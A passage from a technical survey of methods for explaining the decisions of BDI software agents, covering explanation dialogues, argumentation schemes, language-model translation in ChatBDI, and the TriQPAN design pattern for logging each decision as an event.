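The main example is the Mars rover, which is meant to drive to a waypoint, then to a site, and drill. It must believe that the terrain is safe before each drive. In this run, it reaches the waypoint, perceives at time 15 that the terrain is no longer safe, and stays there. The human's version of the run lacks that percept.

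The human asks why the rover did not make the second move at time 17, and the rover asks why it should have. The human names the plan that the rover should have selected at time 16, and the rover asks why it would have selected that plan. The human goes through the plan's guard. The rover agrees that it was at the waypoint and had the goal of reaching the site. The human then claims that, from time 6 until at least time 16, the rover believed the terrain was safe. The rover objects that it did not believe this from time 15 onwards. The human asks why not, and the rover answers that it perceived the change at time 15.

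The dialogue takes twelve moves, six on each side. Although the human came with a question, four of the human's six moves explain the human's own expectation. The dialogue is still efficient, because the two sides agree on two of the three conditions in a line each, and the last line contains the fact that the human lacked. If the human had mentioned the terrain first, the disagreement would have surfaced four lines earlier.

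The dialogue stops at the percept because percepts come from outside the agent. Finding out whether the terrain was really unsafe or the sensor was faulty requires a different kind of investigation. In the same program, the agent can also form a false belief without any percept. The plan for the second drive adds the belief that the rover is at the site as soon as it issues the command to move. If the wheels only spun, the rover would still believe that it had arrived. The dialogue would correctly trace this belief to the plan, but the human would have to notice that the plan was at fault.

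### Two plans of equal priority

In the second example, a robot inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store. Today both the walls and the barrels are due for inspection. The two plans have equal priority, and the robot happens to inspect the barrels. The human believes the walls come first.

The human asks why the robot did not inspect the wall, and the robot asks why it should have. The human cites the wall plan, and the robot replies that it selected the barrel plan. The human answers that the wall plan has precedence, and the dialogue ends.

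The robot now knows what the disagreement is about, but the human, who asked the question, does not. The human has learned only that the robot selected the barrel plan. The robot may rank barrels above walls, rank them equally, or not have known that the walls were due. Dennis and Oren note that telling the human is outside the scope of the dialogue but easy to do. They are probably right that it is easy, but a system that leaves it out has not explained anything to its user.

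The example also changed between the 2021 and 2022 versions of the work. In the 2021 version, Dennis and Oren ranked all plans in a strict order, and the robot ranked barrels above walls, so the human had the order wrong. The 2022 version allows ties, so the true answer to the human's question is that the robot chose at random between two equally good plans, which none of the moves can express.

### What the rules guarantee

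Dennis and Oren prove several results about these dialogues.

What each party records about the other remains accurate, provided that it was accurate to begin with. This follows from the ban on bluffing.

A participant can always reply to an open move. The proof goes through the moves one at a time. If a participant has asserted a plan, their trace must contain the beliefs in the plan's guard, so they can answer "why this plan?". If they have asserted a belief, a percept or an earlier plan must have added it, so they can answer "why this belief?". If a participant hears of a plan they don't know, they can say so.

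Every dialogue ends because each move either closes the discussion of a point immediately or leads back to an earlier moment. Answers lead from an action to the plan behind it, from the plan to the beliefs in its guard, and from a belief to whatever produced it. The earliest moment is time 0, a perceive stage, so the questions have to stop there.

If the two parties disagree about which action the agent performed, their dialogue ends with one of three moves: a plan missing from one party's library, a claim of precedence, or a percept. At least one party can then identify the disagreement. If their traces are identical, the dialogue reveals no disagreement.

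This is the most important result because it means that the dialogue can get from a surprising action to its root cause. But one dialogue may reveal only one disagreement, so the parties might have to correct their traces and start again, and the method doesn't cover how to correct them. The result is also limited by the ties in the 2022 version. Suppose the human at the waste store also knows that the two plans rank equally, and that their copy of the program happened to pick the wall. The parties now agree on every plan, priority and percept, yet they expect different actions. The precedence move covers plans of equal rank, so the human can truthfully make it, but the rules then have the robot record that the human ranks walls strictly higher. The dialogue ends with a precedence move, consistent with the theorem, but points to a disagreement that does not exist. The robot's record of the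 human's views also becomes inaccurate, contrary to the earlier result. This problem cannot arise in the 2021 version, which uses a strict order.

### How long a dialogue can get

Dennis and Oren also give an upper bound on the number of moves. Let g be the number of beliefs in a plan's guard, k the number of plans, and T the number of time steps. Because nobody may repeat a move, a single line of questioning can contain only so many assertions of plans, at most k for each time step. Each time somebody asks why the agent selected a plan, the conversation can split into g branches, one for each belief. The bound is therefore

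```
O(g^(T·k))
```

that is, g raised to the power of T times k. Dennis and Oren describe this as polynomial in the size of the plan library and the guards. It is polynomial in g if T and k are fixed, but it grows exponentially with the number of plans and with the length of the run. The rover has four plans with up to three beliefs in each guard, and its question concerns the eighteenth time step. The formula gives 3 to the power of 72, or about 2 × 10^34 moves, for a dialogue that took twelve.

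The true maximum is far lower because the rule against repetition applies to the whole dialogue, while the derivation uses it only within a single branch. Participants can also assert a plan only if it is the one selected in their own trace, and a trace has one selected plan per cycle. The rover's eighteen time steps make six cycles, so the two parties can assert at most twelve plans between them. Those plans have at most 36 beliefs in their guards, and each assertion allows only a few different replies, so the total is at most a few hundred moves. In general, the limit grows roughly in proportion to g times T, which is manageable for software.

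Without the rule, the number of beliefs to discuss could grow exponentially. Each of the three beliefs in a guard might come from an earlier plan with three beliefs of its own, giving nine beliefs to discuss, then 27, and so on. These branches often lead back to the same few plans. The rule lets the parties discuss each of those plans once and treat any later question about it as already answered.

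Even so, a few hundred moves is much more than a person would put up with. Davies and Esfandiari object that users may have to ask a long chain of why-questions before they reach the decisive factor. Suppose somebody first notices the coffee agent as it sets off for the kitchen, and does not know that a staff card was available. They need seven questions to reach the percept: why the agent is going to the kitchen, why it selected that plan, why it believed `step2`, why it selected the plan for fetching its own card, why it had the goal of getting a card, why it selected the kitchen plan, and why it believed that a card was available. Davies and Esfandiari would rather have a program search the trace for the point of divergence.

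The dialogue is useful when neither party can see the other's trace, which is always the case when one of them keeps their trace in their head. A program with access to both traces could compare them directly, without a dialogue.

### Avoiding digressions

The basic rules allow many pointless moves. A participant can ask about any belief in a guard, even one that both parties accept, and follow it back to its origin. Dennis and Oren admit that their system produces many dialogues with digressions that look redundant to people. They picked the two published examples from a large number of dialogues because these two made intuitive sense.

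In the 2022 version they therefore added a strategy for finding disagreements. A participant may ask why only about something that conflicts with their own trace:

- They ask why the agent did A only if A is not in their trace at that time, and why it didn't do A only if it is.
- They ask why it selected a plan only if their trace has a different one at that point.
- They ask why it held a belief only if they think it didn't, and the other way round.

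The participant asks a why-question whenever the strategy allows one, choosing at random if it allows several. Dennis and Oren prove that every open move still has a reply under these restrictions.

The rover dialogue fits this pattern. The rover does not question the waypoint or the goal because both match its own trace, and only the belief about the terrain leads to a further question. The strategy does not control which belief a participant brings up first, so some unnecessary lines remain. Dennis and Oren suggest that participants could avoid more of them by modelling what the other party knows and wants.

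Dennis and Oren distinguish this kind of dialogue from a confirmatory one, in which the parties want to establish that they have reasoned in the same way. The simplest approach in a confirmatory dialogue is instead to ask why at every opportunity and accept only when no other move is left. That could mean checking the entire trace, and they leave better strategies for later.

A trainee may correctly predict that the agent will go to the kitchen and still want to know why, which is an ordinary question. The disagreement strategy doesn't let them ask it, because their own trace contains the same action.

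### Whether a person can take part

Dennis and Oren say that participants may have only partial access to the run, but their formal model gives each participant a complete trace, with the agent's beliefs at every time step, its selected plans, and a plan library with priorities. Dennis and Oren also state that both parties must apply the rules of SimpleBDI correctly to their own version of the program. People rarely meet these conditions, although two copies of a program do.

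The dialogue can get stuck when a human knows that the terrain is unsafe but forgets that the rover needs safe terrain to move. The human asks why the rover did not move, and the rover asks why they expected it to. They name the plan, and the rover asks why it would have selected that plan. To answer, the human must assert every belief in the guard, including that the terrain was safe. They don't believe that, and they may assert only what is in their trace, so they have no legal reply. The proof that a reply always exists doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a plan's guard held whenever either party's trace shows the plan being selected. The human needs to hear "I only move on safe terrain", and a better-designed dialogue would let the rover say so.

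Forgetting causes a similar problem. If the human has forgotten a belief, their trace contains no percept or plan that removed it, so they cannot answer when the agent asks why they think it was absent. Dennis and Oren recognise that people forget beliefs and overlook rules, but leave such participants for future work.

The rules also treat ignorance as denial, since a belief is either in a participant's trace at a given time or absent from it. Someone with no opinion about whether a staff card was available therefore counts as thinking that none was. When the agent tells them that one was, they cannot accept this, because participants can accept only what their own trace already contains. They can object or ask why, but they have no move for acknowledging new information. Since M stays fixed, they cannot learn anything until the dialogue is over. Dennis and Oren mention letting participants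 update their traces during the dialogue, which would require new moves for withdrawing earlier claims.

*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) describes a dialogue game for medical experts who have to agree on a recommendation. The game separates questions that SimpleBDI combines in a single "why". Participants can ask for an explanation of something they accept but don't understand, a justification of something they reject, or a clarification of a term. Under the disagreement strategy, every why-question in Dennis and Oren's dialogue is a request for justification. But the coffee visitor who didn't know about the card wants an explanation, and anyone puzzled by `step2` wants a clarification.

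This suggests that the method suits pairs of software agents better than the human listeners its designers had in mind. Yan (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, lists it among the ways one BDI agent could ask another for an explanation. Such agents can hold complete traces, follow the execution semantics without mistakes, and handle a dialogue of a hundred moves.

Winikoff and colleagues raise a different objection in *AgentSpeaX*, that the dialogue relies on explanatory machinery that runs alongside the agent and does not come directly from its execution semantics. This seems unfair to agents written in SimpleBDI, whose traces record exactly what the interpreter did. The objection is reasonable for a Jason agent, because the explanation would describe a translation of its program. If the translation got a priority wrong, the dialogue would accurately explain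 the translated program's behaviour but could be wrong about the original agent's.

### A test with people

Dennis and Oren expected their dialogue to improve understanding, but they did not test it on users. The nearest thing to a test is in *Dialogue-Based Explanations of Reasoning in Rule-based Systems*, where Xu, Collenette and colleagues, including Dennis, adapt the idea to programs that draw conclusions by chaining if-then rules. They point out that the original claim had not been evaluated.

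Their program gives advice about Covid-19 restrictions. A user who disagrees with its conclusion can ask why, and the program answers with the last rule it applied and the facts that made the rule fit. It then offers a choice of follow-up questions. When the user asks why it does not believe something, it asks why the user does, much as the rover did. In one example, the program tells Sarah to isolate because she has been in contact with an infected person and has not taken a test. The user knows that Sarah has had a negative PCR result and has a rule that anybody with such a result has taken a test. The dialogue reveals that the program lacks this rule.

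Xu and colleagues recruited 24 staff and students from the computer science department at the University of Manchester. Each worked through two of six scenarios in which their facts or rules differed from the program's. Twenty participants preferred the dialogue to a proof tree, which is a diagram of the program's whole chain of reasoning. Eighteen found the dialogue easy.

This is encouraging, particularly since the method is meant for finding the source of a disagreement, which was the participants' task. But the experimenters gave each participant the facts and rules to reason from, a complete model that real users would lack. The participants were also computer scientists, who are probably better than most people at following rules exactly. The program lacked the plans, priorities, actions and changes over time that cause most of the difficulty with BDI agents. The proof trees had fewer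 than ten levels, so the study doesn't show how people cope with long chains of questions.

In *Explanation through Dialogue for Reasoning Systems*, Xu (2023) planned to extend the dialogue to users who agree with the program's conclusion but want to know how the program reached it. The trainee who correctly predicted the agent's trip to the kitchen could then ask about it.

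## Arguments turned into natural language

Dennis and Oren's dialogue follows a disputed belief back to the percept or plan that produced it. This is not enough if the agent has received conflicting information. Suppose the coffee agent can't see into Ann's office and has to ask her colleagues where she is. Ben, who shares the office, says Ann is in, but Rita, the receptionist, says Ann is out. Both messages are in the trace, but a listener will want to know why the agent believed Rita and not Ben.

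An argument can answer this question. It has premises that support a conclusion, and it can include the objections the agent considered and why they failed. The goal-plan tree gives "Ann was not in her office" only as a belief, whereas an argument adds the grounds for it. Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos (2021), in *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence*, similarly maintain that argumentation can show step by step how a system reaches a decision and can deal with uncertain or conflicting information.

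### Attack and acceptability

Most of this work builds on a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, which ignores the content of arguments and considers only which of them attack which others. One argument attacks another if it contradicts the other's conclusion or one of its premises. The coffee agent might have three arguments:

- A: Ben shares Ann's office and says she is in, so she is in.
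- B: Rita is the receptionist and says Ann is out, so she is out.
- C: Ben has been working from home all week, so he is not a reliable source on this.

A and B attack each other because their conclusions conflict. C attacks A, and nothing attacks C, so the agent accepts C and rejects A. Only A attacked B, so the agent can accept B as well. In Dung's terms, the set containing B and C is admissible because its members don't attack each other and together they attack every argument that attacks either one. The agent can now explain that it believed Rita because Ben had not been in the building.

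Without C, the outcome would depend on the acceptability semantics, the rule for deciding which arguments to accept. Under *grounded* semantics, the agent starts from arguments that nothing attacks and adds only arguments that the accepted ones defend. It would accept neither A nor B, and an honest explanation would be that it couldn't tell where Ann was. Under *preferred* semantics, the agent looks for the largest admissible sets. It would find two, one with A and one with B, and would need a reason beyond the arguments themselves to choose between them.

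### From a scheme to a sentence

Developers use argumentation schemes to avoid writing every argument by hand. The reasoning in a scheme is defeasible, meaning its conclusion holds only until something defeats it. The philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues catalogued many schemes from everyday, legal and scientific reasoning. Each scheme can have critical questions, which are the objections most likely to defeat an argument of that kind.

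Panisson and colleagues brought schemes into Jason. Engelmann (2022), in *Intentional dialogues in multi-agent systems based on ontologies and argumentation*, explains their method with a scheme called *role to know*: if somebody's role implies knowledge of a subject, and they assert something about that subject, then it is true. With shorter variable names, the scheme looks like this in Jason:

```
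defeasible_rule(C, [role(Ag,R), role_to_know(R,D),
                    asserts(Ag,C), about(C,D)])[as(role_to_know)].
```

C is the conclusion, the square brackets after it hold the four premises, and the annotation at the end names the scheme. The agent stores this rule as a belief. To build an argument, it looks for other beliefs that match all four premises. Engelmann's example is a doctor called John who asserts that smoking causes cancer. The coffee agent could use these beliefs:

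```
role(rita, receptionist)
role_to_know(receptionist, staff_whereabouts)
asserts(rita, out(ann))
about(out(ann), staff_whereabouts)
```

They fit the rule if Ag is Rita, R is receptionist, D is staff whereabouts and C is `out(ann)`, so the agent has an argument that Ann is out.

The scheme has four critical questions. Does being a receptionist imply knowing whether Ann is out? Is Rita reliable? Did she say it? Is she the receptionist? Each question corresponds to a belief the agent can check. Ben's argument uses the same scheme but fails the reliability question.

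The agent produces English from a template attached to the scheme, a fixed text with a gap for each variable. Filling the gaps gives "Rita is a receptionist, and receptionists know about staff whereabouts. Rita asserts Ann is out, therefore we should believe that Ann is out." The text is stiff, but each part corresponds to part of the argument. The agent would also have to translate the arguments about Ben to explain why it didn't believe him.

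This argument supports a belief, which is only one of the six factors behind the coffee agent's trip to fetch its card. The agent would need further schemes, or the goal-plan tree, to explain the other five.

### Hospital beds and a library of schemes

Engelmann used this method in MAIDS, a framework for BDI agents that help people make decisions by talking to them. It connects Jason agents to chatbot software such as Google's Dialogflow and to ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts and rules in a domain. The case study is an assistant for allocating hospital beds. Engelmann notes that fully autonomous systems tend to meet resistance in healthcare, so the human operator makes the final decision, and an operator who doesn't understand a suggestion may ignore it.

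Ferreira, Panisson and colleagues, in *Explaining Semantic Reasoning using Argumentation*, show how the assistant explains itself. An operator wants to put a patient who needs minimal care into bed 101b, and the assistant objects. Its explanation chains four arguments:

1. The patient in bed 101a needs semi-intensive care, so 101a is a semi-intensive bed.
2. Bed 101a is in room 101, so 101 is a semi-intensive room.
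3. Bed 101b is in the same room, so it is a semi-intensive bed too.
4. The new patient needs a different level of care, so bed 101b is unsuitable.

The generated answer is eight sentences long and mentions semi-intensive care seven times. A nurse would probably just say that the other patient in the room needs semi-intensive care.

The agent gets these conclusions by querying a separate program, a semantic reasoner, which applies rules from the hospital's ontology. Domain experts wrote 40 such rules. The reasoner returns its answer with the facts and rules it used, and the agent converts each rule into a scheme and rebuilds the chain of arguments. This helps make the explanation faithful, because it follows the steps of the actual computation.

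However, the bed example does not need a theory of attack, since nobody raises an objection. The conversion also changes the rules slightly, because the reasoner applies them without exceptions but the agent treats them as defeasible. An agent with a strong enough counterargument could reject a conclusion the reasoner had derived, and the explanation would no longer match the reasoner's answer.

Engelmann tested the assistant on real hospital data with professionals who allocate beds. The professionals agreed or strongly agreed that their dialogues met a published list of requirements for task-oriented dialogue systems. This suggests the conversations worked well, but it is not evidence that the explanations improved allocations.

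*A Knowledge Base of Argumentation Schemes for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Ferreira, Engelmann and colleagues, describes a larger library that now includes the 40 hospital rules. It has 73 schemes: the hospital ones, 22 general ones from Walton's book and 11 for legal cases. A developer can import a single scheme, all those for one domain, or the whole library. Every scheme comes with its template, so an agent can put any scheme it can use into words.

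The library's demonstration is a fictional murder trial. John is accused of killing Joana, who had seen him steal a chicken and was going to testify against him. One witness says they saw John kill Joana, while another says she was with John at the time. The two testimonies cancel out until the agent learns that the second witness is married to John. It then applies a scheme about bias, rejects her testimony and concludes that John killed Joana intentionally.

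The last step uses a scheme that infers intention from motive. One of its premises is that a motive makes it *more likely* that somebody acted intentionally. The template leaves out this premise, which could matter a great deal in court, so the English text goes straight from John having a motive and doing the deed to the conclusion that he did it intentionally. A template can't add a reason while the agent is running, but its developer can write it so that an argument sounds stronger than it is.

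### Arguments that choose the goal

Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla (2020), in *Argumentation-Based Agents that Explain Their Decisions*, use arguments to make the agent's decisions as well as to explain them. In the usual BDI model, a desire either becomes an intention or does not. They adopt a finer model by Castelfranchi and Paglieri, in which a goal has to pass four stages:

| Stage | What the agent considers | Status of a goal that passes |
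|---|---|---|
| Activation | Is there a reason to want this? | active (a desire) |
| Evaluation | Does anything make it impossible? | pursuable |
| Deliberation | Is it compatible with the other goals, or the most valuable? | chosen |
| Checking | Is there a plan, and does its context hold? | executive (an intention) |

At each stage, the agent builds the relevant arguments and works out which are acceptable. The result determines whether the goal moves to the next stage. A structure called the goal memory records each status the goal reached or failed to reach, along with the arguments and attacks that led to each outcome.

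The example is Bob, a rescue robot that takes severely injured people to hospital and sends everyone else to a shelter. Its rules treat a fracture as severe in general, but not if it is in the arm. An open fracture is always severe. Bob finds a man with an open fracture of the arm and takes him to hospital.

Suppose somebody asks why Bob didn't send the man to the shelter. A *partial* explanation uses only the arguments that Bob accepted, while a *complete* one adds the rejected arguments and the attacks between arguments. The complete answer is that the man had a fracture, which suggested a severe injury. The fracture was in his arm, which suggested otherwise, but it was open, so Bob concluded that the injury was severe. This answers a contrastive question better because it includes the case for the shelter and why that case failed. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues also find that the partial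 answer does not fully explain why Bob rejected the shelter.

They wrote the English answers themselves, and the partial one contains a slip. It lists that the man had a fracture, that it was in his arm and that it was open, and concludes that he was *therefore* severely injured. But the fracture's location was a reason to think the injury was *not* severe. The answer includes the location because nothing attacks that fact, so Bob accepts it along with the others. The English sentence leaves out which premise supports which conclusion, information that the formal arguments contain.

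A bigger problem arises at the evaluation stage, where Bob considers whether the hospital has a bed. It believes that no bed is available, but also that a new bed has arrived, which suggests that one is. The two arguments attack each other, and preferred semantics gives two acceptable sets. Like a person thinking wishfully, Bob picks the set in which there is a bed because the other would block its goal. The goal memory stores the conflict, but the reason for resolving it this way is not an argument, so no explanation will include it. The printed answers don't mention beds. They draw only on the activation stage, although the definition of a complete explanation covers all four stages.

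Grounded semantics would handle this case better. Bob would accept neither argument about the bed, and the goal would advance because no accepted argument ruled it out. The man would still go to hospital, but Bob would have to say it didn't know whether there was a bed for him.

Another difficulty is that the definition of attack ignores whether a rule has exceptions, so the argument from the arm and the argument from the open fracture attack each other. Preferred semantics would then permit a second outcome, in which the injury is not severe and the man goes to the shelter. In Bob's goal memory for the hospital goal, however, the argument from the open fracture attacks the argument from the arm, but not the reverse.

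In *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues later rebuilt the model on ASPIC+, a standard argumentation framework in which an argument cannot rebut a conclusion drawn by a rule that has no exceptions. This should remove the ambiguity. They also proved that arguments support every change in a goal's status, and their simulator, ArgAgent, generates the English text itself.

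### Proof dialogues about plans

*Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation*, a 2014 paper by Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues in Aberdeen, demonstrates a system that uses generated text to explain a joint plan for people and software while they carry it out. The plan already exists but has choice points, where arguments built from a set of rules determine which branch to take.

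In their example, a drone has finished taking photographs and should fly back to base, but it tells its operator that it is going to airfield B instead. The operator asks why it rejected the base, and the answer is that a malfunction requires an immediate landing. The operator then asks about airfield A and learns that visibility there is too low for a visual landing. Asking further, the operator finds out that the airfield also lacks the instrument landing system needed for an automated landing. The answers are in basic English, but the operator has to phrase questions with the system's internal symbols, such as `alpA` for an automated landing at airfield A.

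The system finds these answers through a proof dialogue, which, unlike Dennis and Oren's, establishes whether an argument is acceptable. *Argument Based Plan Explanation*, a later chapter from the same project, describes a simple version for grounded semantics. A proponent puts forward an argument, and then the opponent and proponent take turns, each of which must attack the other's last argument. The proponent may not repeat an argument, and whoever makes the last move wins.

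For the coffee agent, the proponent would begin with Rita's report that Ann is out. The opponent would reply with Ben's report that she is in, and the proponent would answer that Ben has been at home all week. The opponent would have no reply, so the agent is right to accept that Ann is out. If a user plays the opponent, the explanation covers only the objections they raise, which keeps it short.

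Unlike in Dennis and Oren's dialogue, the user can also add or delete facts during the conversation, and the system then reconsiders its actions. For example, an operator can tell the system that the fog has lifted at airfield A.

Preferences are harder to explain in this way. In the chapter, another drone must choose between a distant runway, which it can reach only by using reserve fuel, and a nearer one that is too short for it to land safely with its heavy equipment. It prefers to use the reserve, but this preference is a ranking of the rules, not an argument, so the dialogue can't explain it directly. The coffee agent's preference for the kitchen over the shop would be hard to explain for the same reason if the system stored it as a ranking.

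### Arguments that decide and arguments that justify

Bob and the drone build their arguments before they act, and the outcome of those arguments determines what they do. A record of the arguments is therefore part of the execution trace, and an explanation that draws on it can be faithful.

Argumentation can also start after the decision. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020) takes a finished plan from an automated planner and builds arguments for its steps. Under its scheme for actions, roughly, we should do an action because its preconditions hold now and doing it leads to a new state in which the goal holds. For example, the planner should lift block A off block B because nothing is on top of A, and lifting it puts A on the table, where it needs to be.

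This is a useful check that a plan works, and critical questions let the user probe it further. But the scheme uses no information about how the planner found the plan or what else it considered. For the coffee agent, it would produce equally good arguments for making coffee in the kitchen and for buying it at the shop, so it can't explain why the agent chose the kitchen.

An argument can survive every objection and still be a rationalisation, like the annotations a developer adds to a goal-plan tree afterwards. Suppose a Jason agent picks the kitchen plan because it comes first in the program. Nothing defeats the argument that the agent should go to the kitchen because the coffee there is free, but the price played no part in its choice.

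The hospital assistant is an intermediate case, since it builds its arguments afterwards but takes them from the reasoner's own steps. The *role to know* scheme can be used to make a decision or only to explain it afterwards. A programmer might make the office plan applicable only if the agent has an acceptable argument that Ann is in. Rita's report would then have helped to rule out the office. Or the agent might act on whichever message arrived last and build an argument only when somebody asks. It would produce the same sentence about Rita in both cases, so a listener could not tell which had happened.

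Whether an explanation must give the system's actual reasoning depends on what the listener needs. A hospital operator deciding whether to follow a suggestion mostly needs to know whether it is good, and a sound justification helps with that however the system arrived at the suggestion. Somebody investigating why a robot took a patient to a hospital without a free bed needs the arguments the robot actually used.

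### From a formal answer to English

Every approach to explaining BDI agents has to turn its formal results, whether factors, dialogue moves or arguments, into sentences. There are three main ways to do this.

Templates are the most predictable method, because you can check each sentence against the data that filled it. They take a fair amount of manual work, since somebody has to write a template for each scheme or type of factor and a phrase for each symbol, so that `out(ann)` becomes "Ann is out". Some logically correct sentences also read badly. *Argument Based Plan Explanation* gives the example of saying that a crane is at one location and not at another, which is redundant because a crane can't be in two places. Readers may also misunderstand "if … then" when it stands for the logical connective. A good generator therefore has to simplify the content before putting it into words.

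Researchers can also write the sentences by hand, as Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues did for Bob. This makes sense in a user study that compares different kinds of reasons, because clumsy grammar could otherwise affect the ratings. But participants then judge text that no program produced, and the writer may unconsciously repair gaps in the formal answer or introduce a mistake, as happened with Bob's patient.

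The newest option is a large language model. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), a paper on adding such models to the agent language ASTRA, found little work so far that integrates them into agent toolkits. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) uses them as an interface that lets people chat with existing Jason agents without changing the agents' source code. An interpreter agent sends the other agents new plans for reporting their beliefs, triggering events and plan libraries. When a person types a message, ChatBDI finds the closest matching expression in the receiving agent's vocabulary and has a language model turn the message into the agents' format. A language model also turns the agents' replies into natural language.

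ChatBDI mostly explains the agent's program. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando try it on the household robot that fetches beer. If the user asks how the robot handles a certain event, ChatBDI fetches the relevant plans and prompts the model to describe them. For the coffee agent, this would produce a readable description of the kitchen, office and shop plans, including that the office plan requires Ann to be in. To find out whether Ann was in when the agent made its choice, the user would need a trace.

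Gatti and colleagues tested only the translation from English into agent messages, on sentences from ten domains. Averaged over the models they tried, ChatBDI matched 82.9% of sentences to the right expression and identified the type of message in 63.6% of cases, but got the exact content right in only 25.2%. Some of the errors were trivial, such as wrong capitals or quotation marks. The experiments used small models on a laptop, so current frontier models would probably do much better.

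Explanations require translation from the agent's messages into English, the opposite direction from the one tested in the experiments. Gatti and colleagues expect this direction to be easier because an agent's message already has an explicit structure, but they warn that the generated text may distort the agent's intent. In their original paper, they acknowledge that translations in both directions may be wrong and call for fail-safe mechanisms.

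Fluency makes such errors hard to notice. Suppose a language model receives the coffee agent's six factors, including the preference for the kitchen over the shop, and has to turn them into a friendly explanation. It might well write that the agent went to the kitchen because the coffee there is free and the shop is further away. Both statements could be true, and the explanation would be more satisfying than the bare preference, but neither reason is among the factors. A template would have produced a duller sentence without the invented reasons.

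To avoid misunderstanding the user, ChatBDI checks each message against the agent's vocabulary and reports that it did not understand if nothing is close enough. The published procedure has no similar check on the text it shows the user. To add one, the explainer could select the reasons, the language model could be used only to phrase them, and every reason in the finished text could then be compared with the original list. The check would also have to look for missing reasons, since a model that condenses six reasons into one sentence may omit the one the user needed.

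## Design patterns that make each decision report itself

All the methods described so far work only if the agent recorded the right information. If it didn't, someone has to add logging to the finished agent, and may find that the program never held the information in a form it could log.

Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024) argue in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)* that developers should build explanation into the agent, so that the agent records every decision it makes. Software engineers already design for qualities such as modularity, usability and interoperability, and Rodriguez and colleagues want them to design for explainability too. Engineers usually achieve such qualities with design patterns, which are proven solutions to recurring problems that developers adapt to their own programs.

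These patterns contrast mainly with the early work of Harbers and colleagues, where the programmer wrote a logging command next to each decision that might need explaining. For instance, when the agent adopted a goal, a second command added the goal and the time to a log. This works, but the programmer has to guess what people will ask. A missing command causes no problem until somebody asks about that decision.

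In a companion paper, *Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design*, Rodriguez and Thangarajah (2024) add that explainable agents help developers find errors faster and help organisations see whether a system might break a rule. They also point out that agents already work by reacting to events, and that industries such as banking have good tools for storing and searching huge streams of events.

### Five steps and one event

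The pattern is called TriQPAN, after the five steps into which it divides every decision:

1. *Trigger.* An event starts the decision. This is usually a percept, but it can also be a change of belief or a newly adopted goal.
2. *Query.* The agent looks up what it needs to know in its own state.
3. *Process.* It works out which actions to take, if any, from the trigger and the query results.
4. *Action.* It carries them out. Updating a belief or writing a file counts as an action, as does moving.
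5. *Notify.* It announces every change of state, then emits one more event that describes the whole decision.

This last event, the `XAgentProcess` event, is the basis of all later explanations. For an agent that chooses the kitchen plan, it would look roughly like this:

```
name:      PlanSelection
trigger:   ReviewPlans
queries:   unattachedGoal  = GetCoffee
           applicablePlans = kitchen 0.3, office 0, shop 0
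criteria:  winner = highest applicability
actions:   attachPlan = kitchen
```

The *XAgProcess Event Overview* on the Explainable Agent Patterns (XAG) project's website defines the queries, criteria and actions as lists that pair any name with any object. The format therefore suits any kind of agent, but an event is valid even if its list of queries is empty.

### What a decision may not do

A decision must not query again after it has acted. Suppose the coffee agent fetched its card, checked that it had the card and set off for the kitchen, all in one process. The result of the check would depend on the first action, and the event would no longer show what the agent knew when it took each action. The developer therefore has to split the process in two. Fetching the card produces the belief `haveCard`, and the notification of this belief triggers the decision to go to the kitchen.

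Any action that changes the agent's own state must also send a notification. Actions that affect only the outside world are exempt, because the agent should perceive their effects later. If the agent cannot perceive them, the store will contain the decision to act but not what happened next.

Finally, a decision must be stateless, meaning it can depend only on its trigger and its query results. For example, an agent that buys shop coffee on every third run can't keep the count in a private variable inside its plan-selection code. It must store the count where the decision can query it, so that the count appears in the event.

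Because of this rule, the same trigger and query results must always lead to the same actions. A developer can therefore rerun the decision code on a recorded event's trigger and query results and compare the outcome with the recorded actions. With the event above, the code compares 0.3, 0 and 0 and selects the kitchen, as recorded. If it selected the shop instead, then either the original decision used something missing from the event, the event is wrong, or somebody has changed the code since.

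The rule also applies to random choices. The robot in Dennis and Oren's waste store picks at random between inspecting walls and barrels, which would break the rule. The developer could comply by making the random number a query result, so that the event shows that the robot chose at random.

However, re-running a decision checks its actions but not its stated criterion. In the published plan-selection code, one line stores the text "highest applicability" and the next picks the plan with the highest applicability, but nothing keeps the two lines consistent. If someone changes the second line to use a different criterion and forgets to update the first, new decisions will still pass the check, because re-running them uses the changed code, but each event will record a false reason.

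Rodriguez and Thangarajah mention two further uses for a complete store of events. A developer can rebuild the agent's state at any past moment, or insert an event to create a "what if" scenario. For example, just before the agent chooses a plan, the developer could insert the news that Ann is in and see whether the agent goes to her office. The developer can then answer a counterfactual question, which is not possible with an ordinary trace. The answer is most reliable for the next decision, because the store does not record how the world would have responded to a different action.

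### A goal engine made of decisions

A developer can apply the pattern to one decision at a time, but the main benefit comes when the interpreter itself consists of such decisions. Rodriguez and colleagues built an engine of this kind for SARL, an open-source agent programming language that works with Java. Each decision's notification triggers the next decision:

- A request to consider the goal `GetCoffee` triggers *goal adoption*. The engine looks up the agent's active goals and either adopts or abandons the new one.
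- If it adopts the goal, the notification triggers *goal activation*.
- If it activates the goal, the notification leads to *plan selection*. The engine finds active goals without a plan, looks up the available plans and their ratings, and attaches the plan with the highest rating.

An observer program copies the events into EventStoreDB, an industrial event store. An event store keeps every change of state as a separate event that people can query later, whereas an ordinary database overwrites old values.

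Developers must mark the data structures that hold beliefs with the label `@Belief`. SARL can then generate the code for reading and updating those beliefs, and every update sends a notification with the stack of goals and plans that led to it. An explainer can therefore find the plan that changed a belief without searching the whole log.

### "Why bad coffee?"

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the engine on a run of the coffee example in which the agent gets coffee from the kitchen and the user asks why the coffee is bad. The question becomes a short program that searches the store for updates to the belief about coffee. It finds one with the value `BAD`, reads the goals and plans attached to it, and fills in a template: "I got BAD Coffee because I selected Plan GetKitchenCoffee to achieve Goal GetCoffee".

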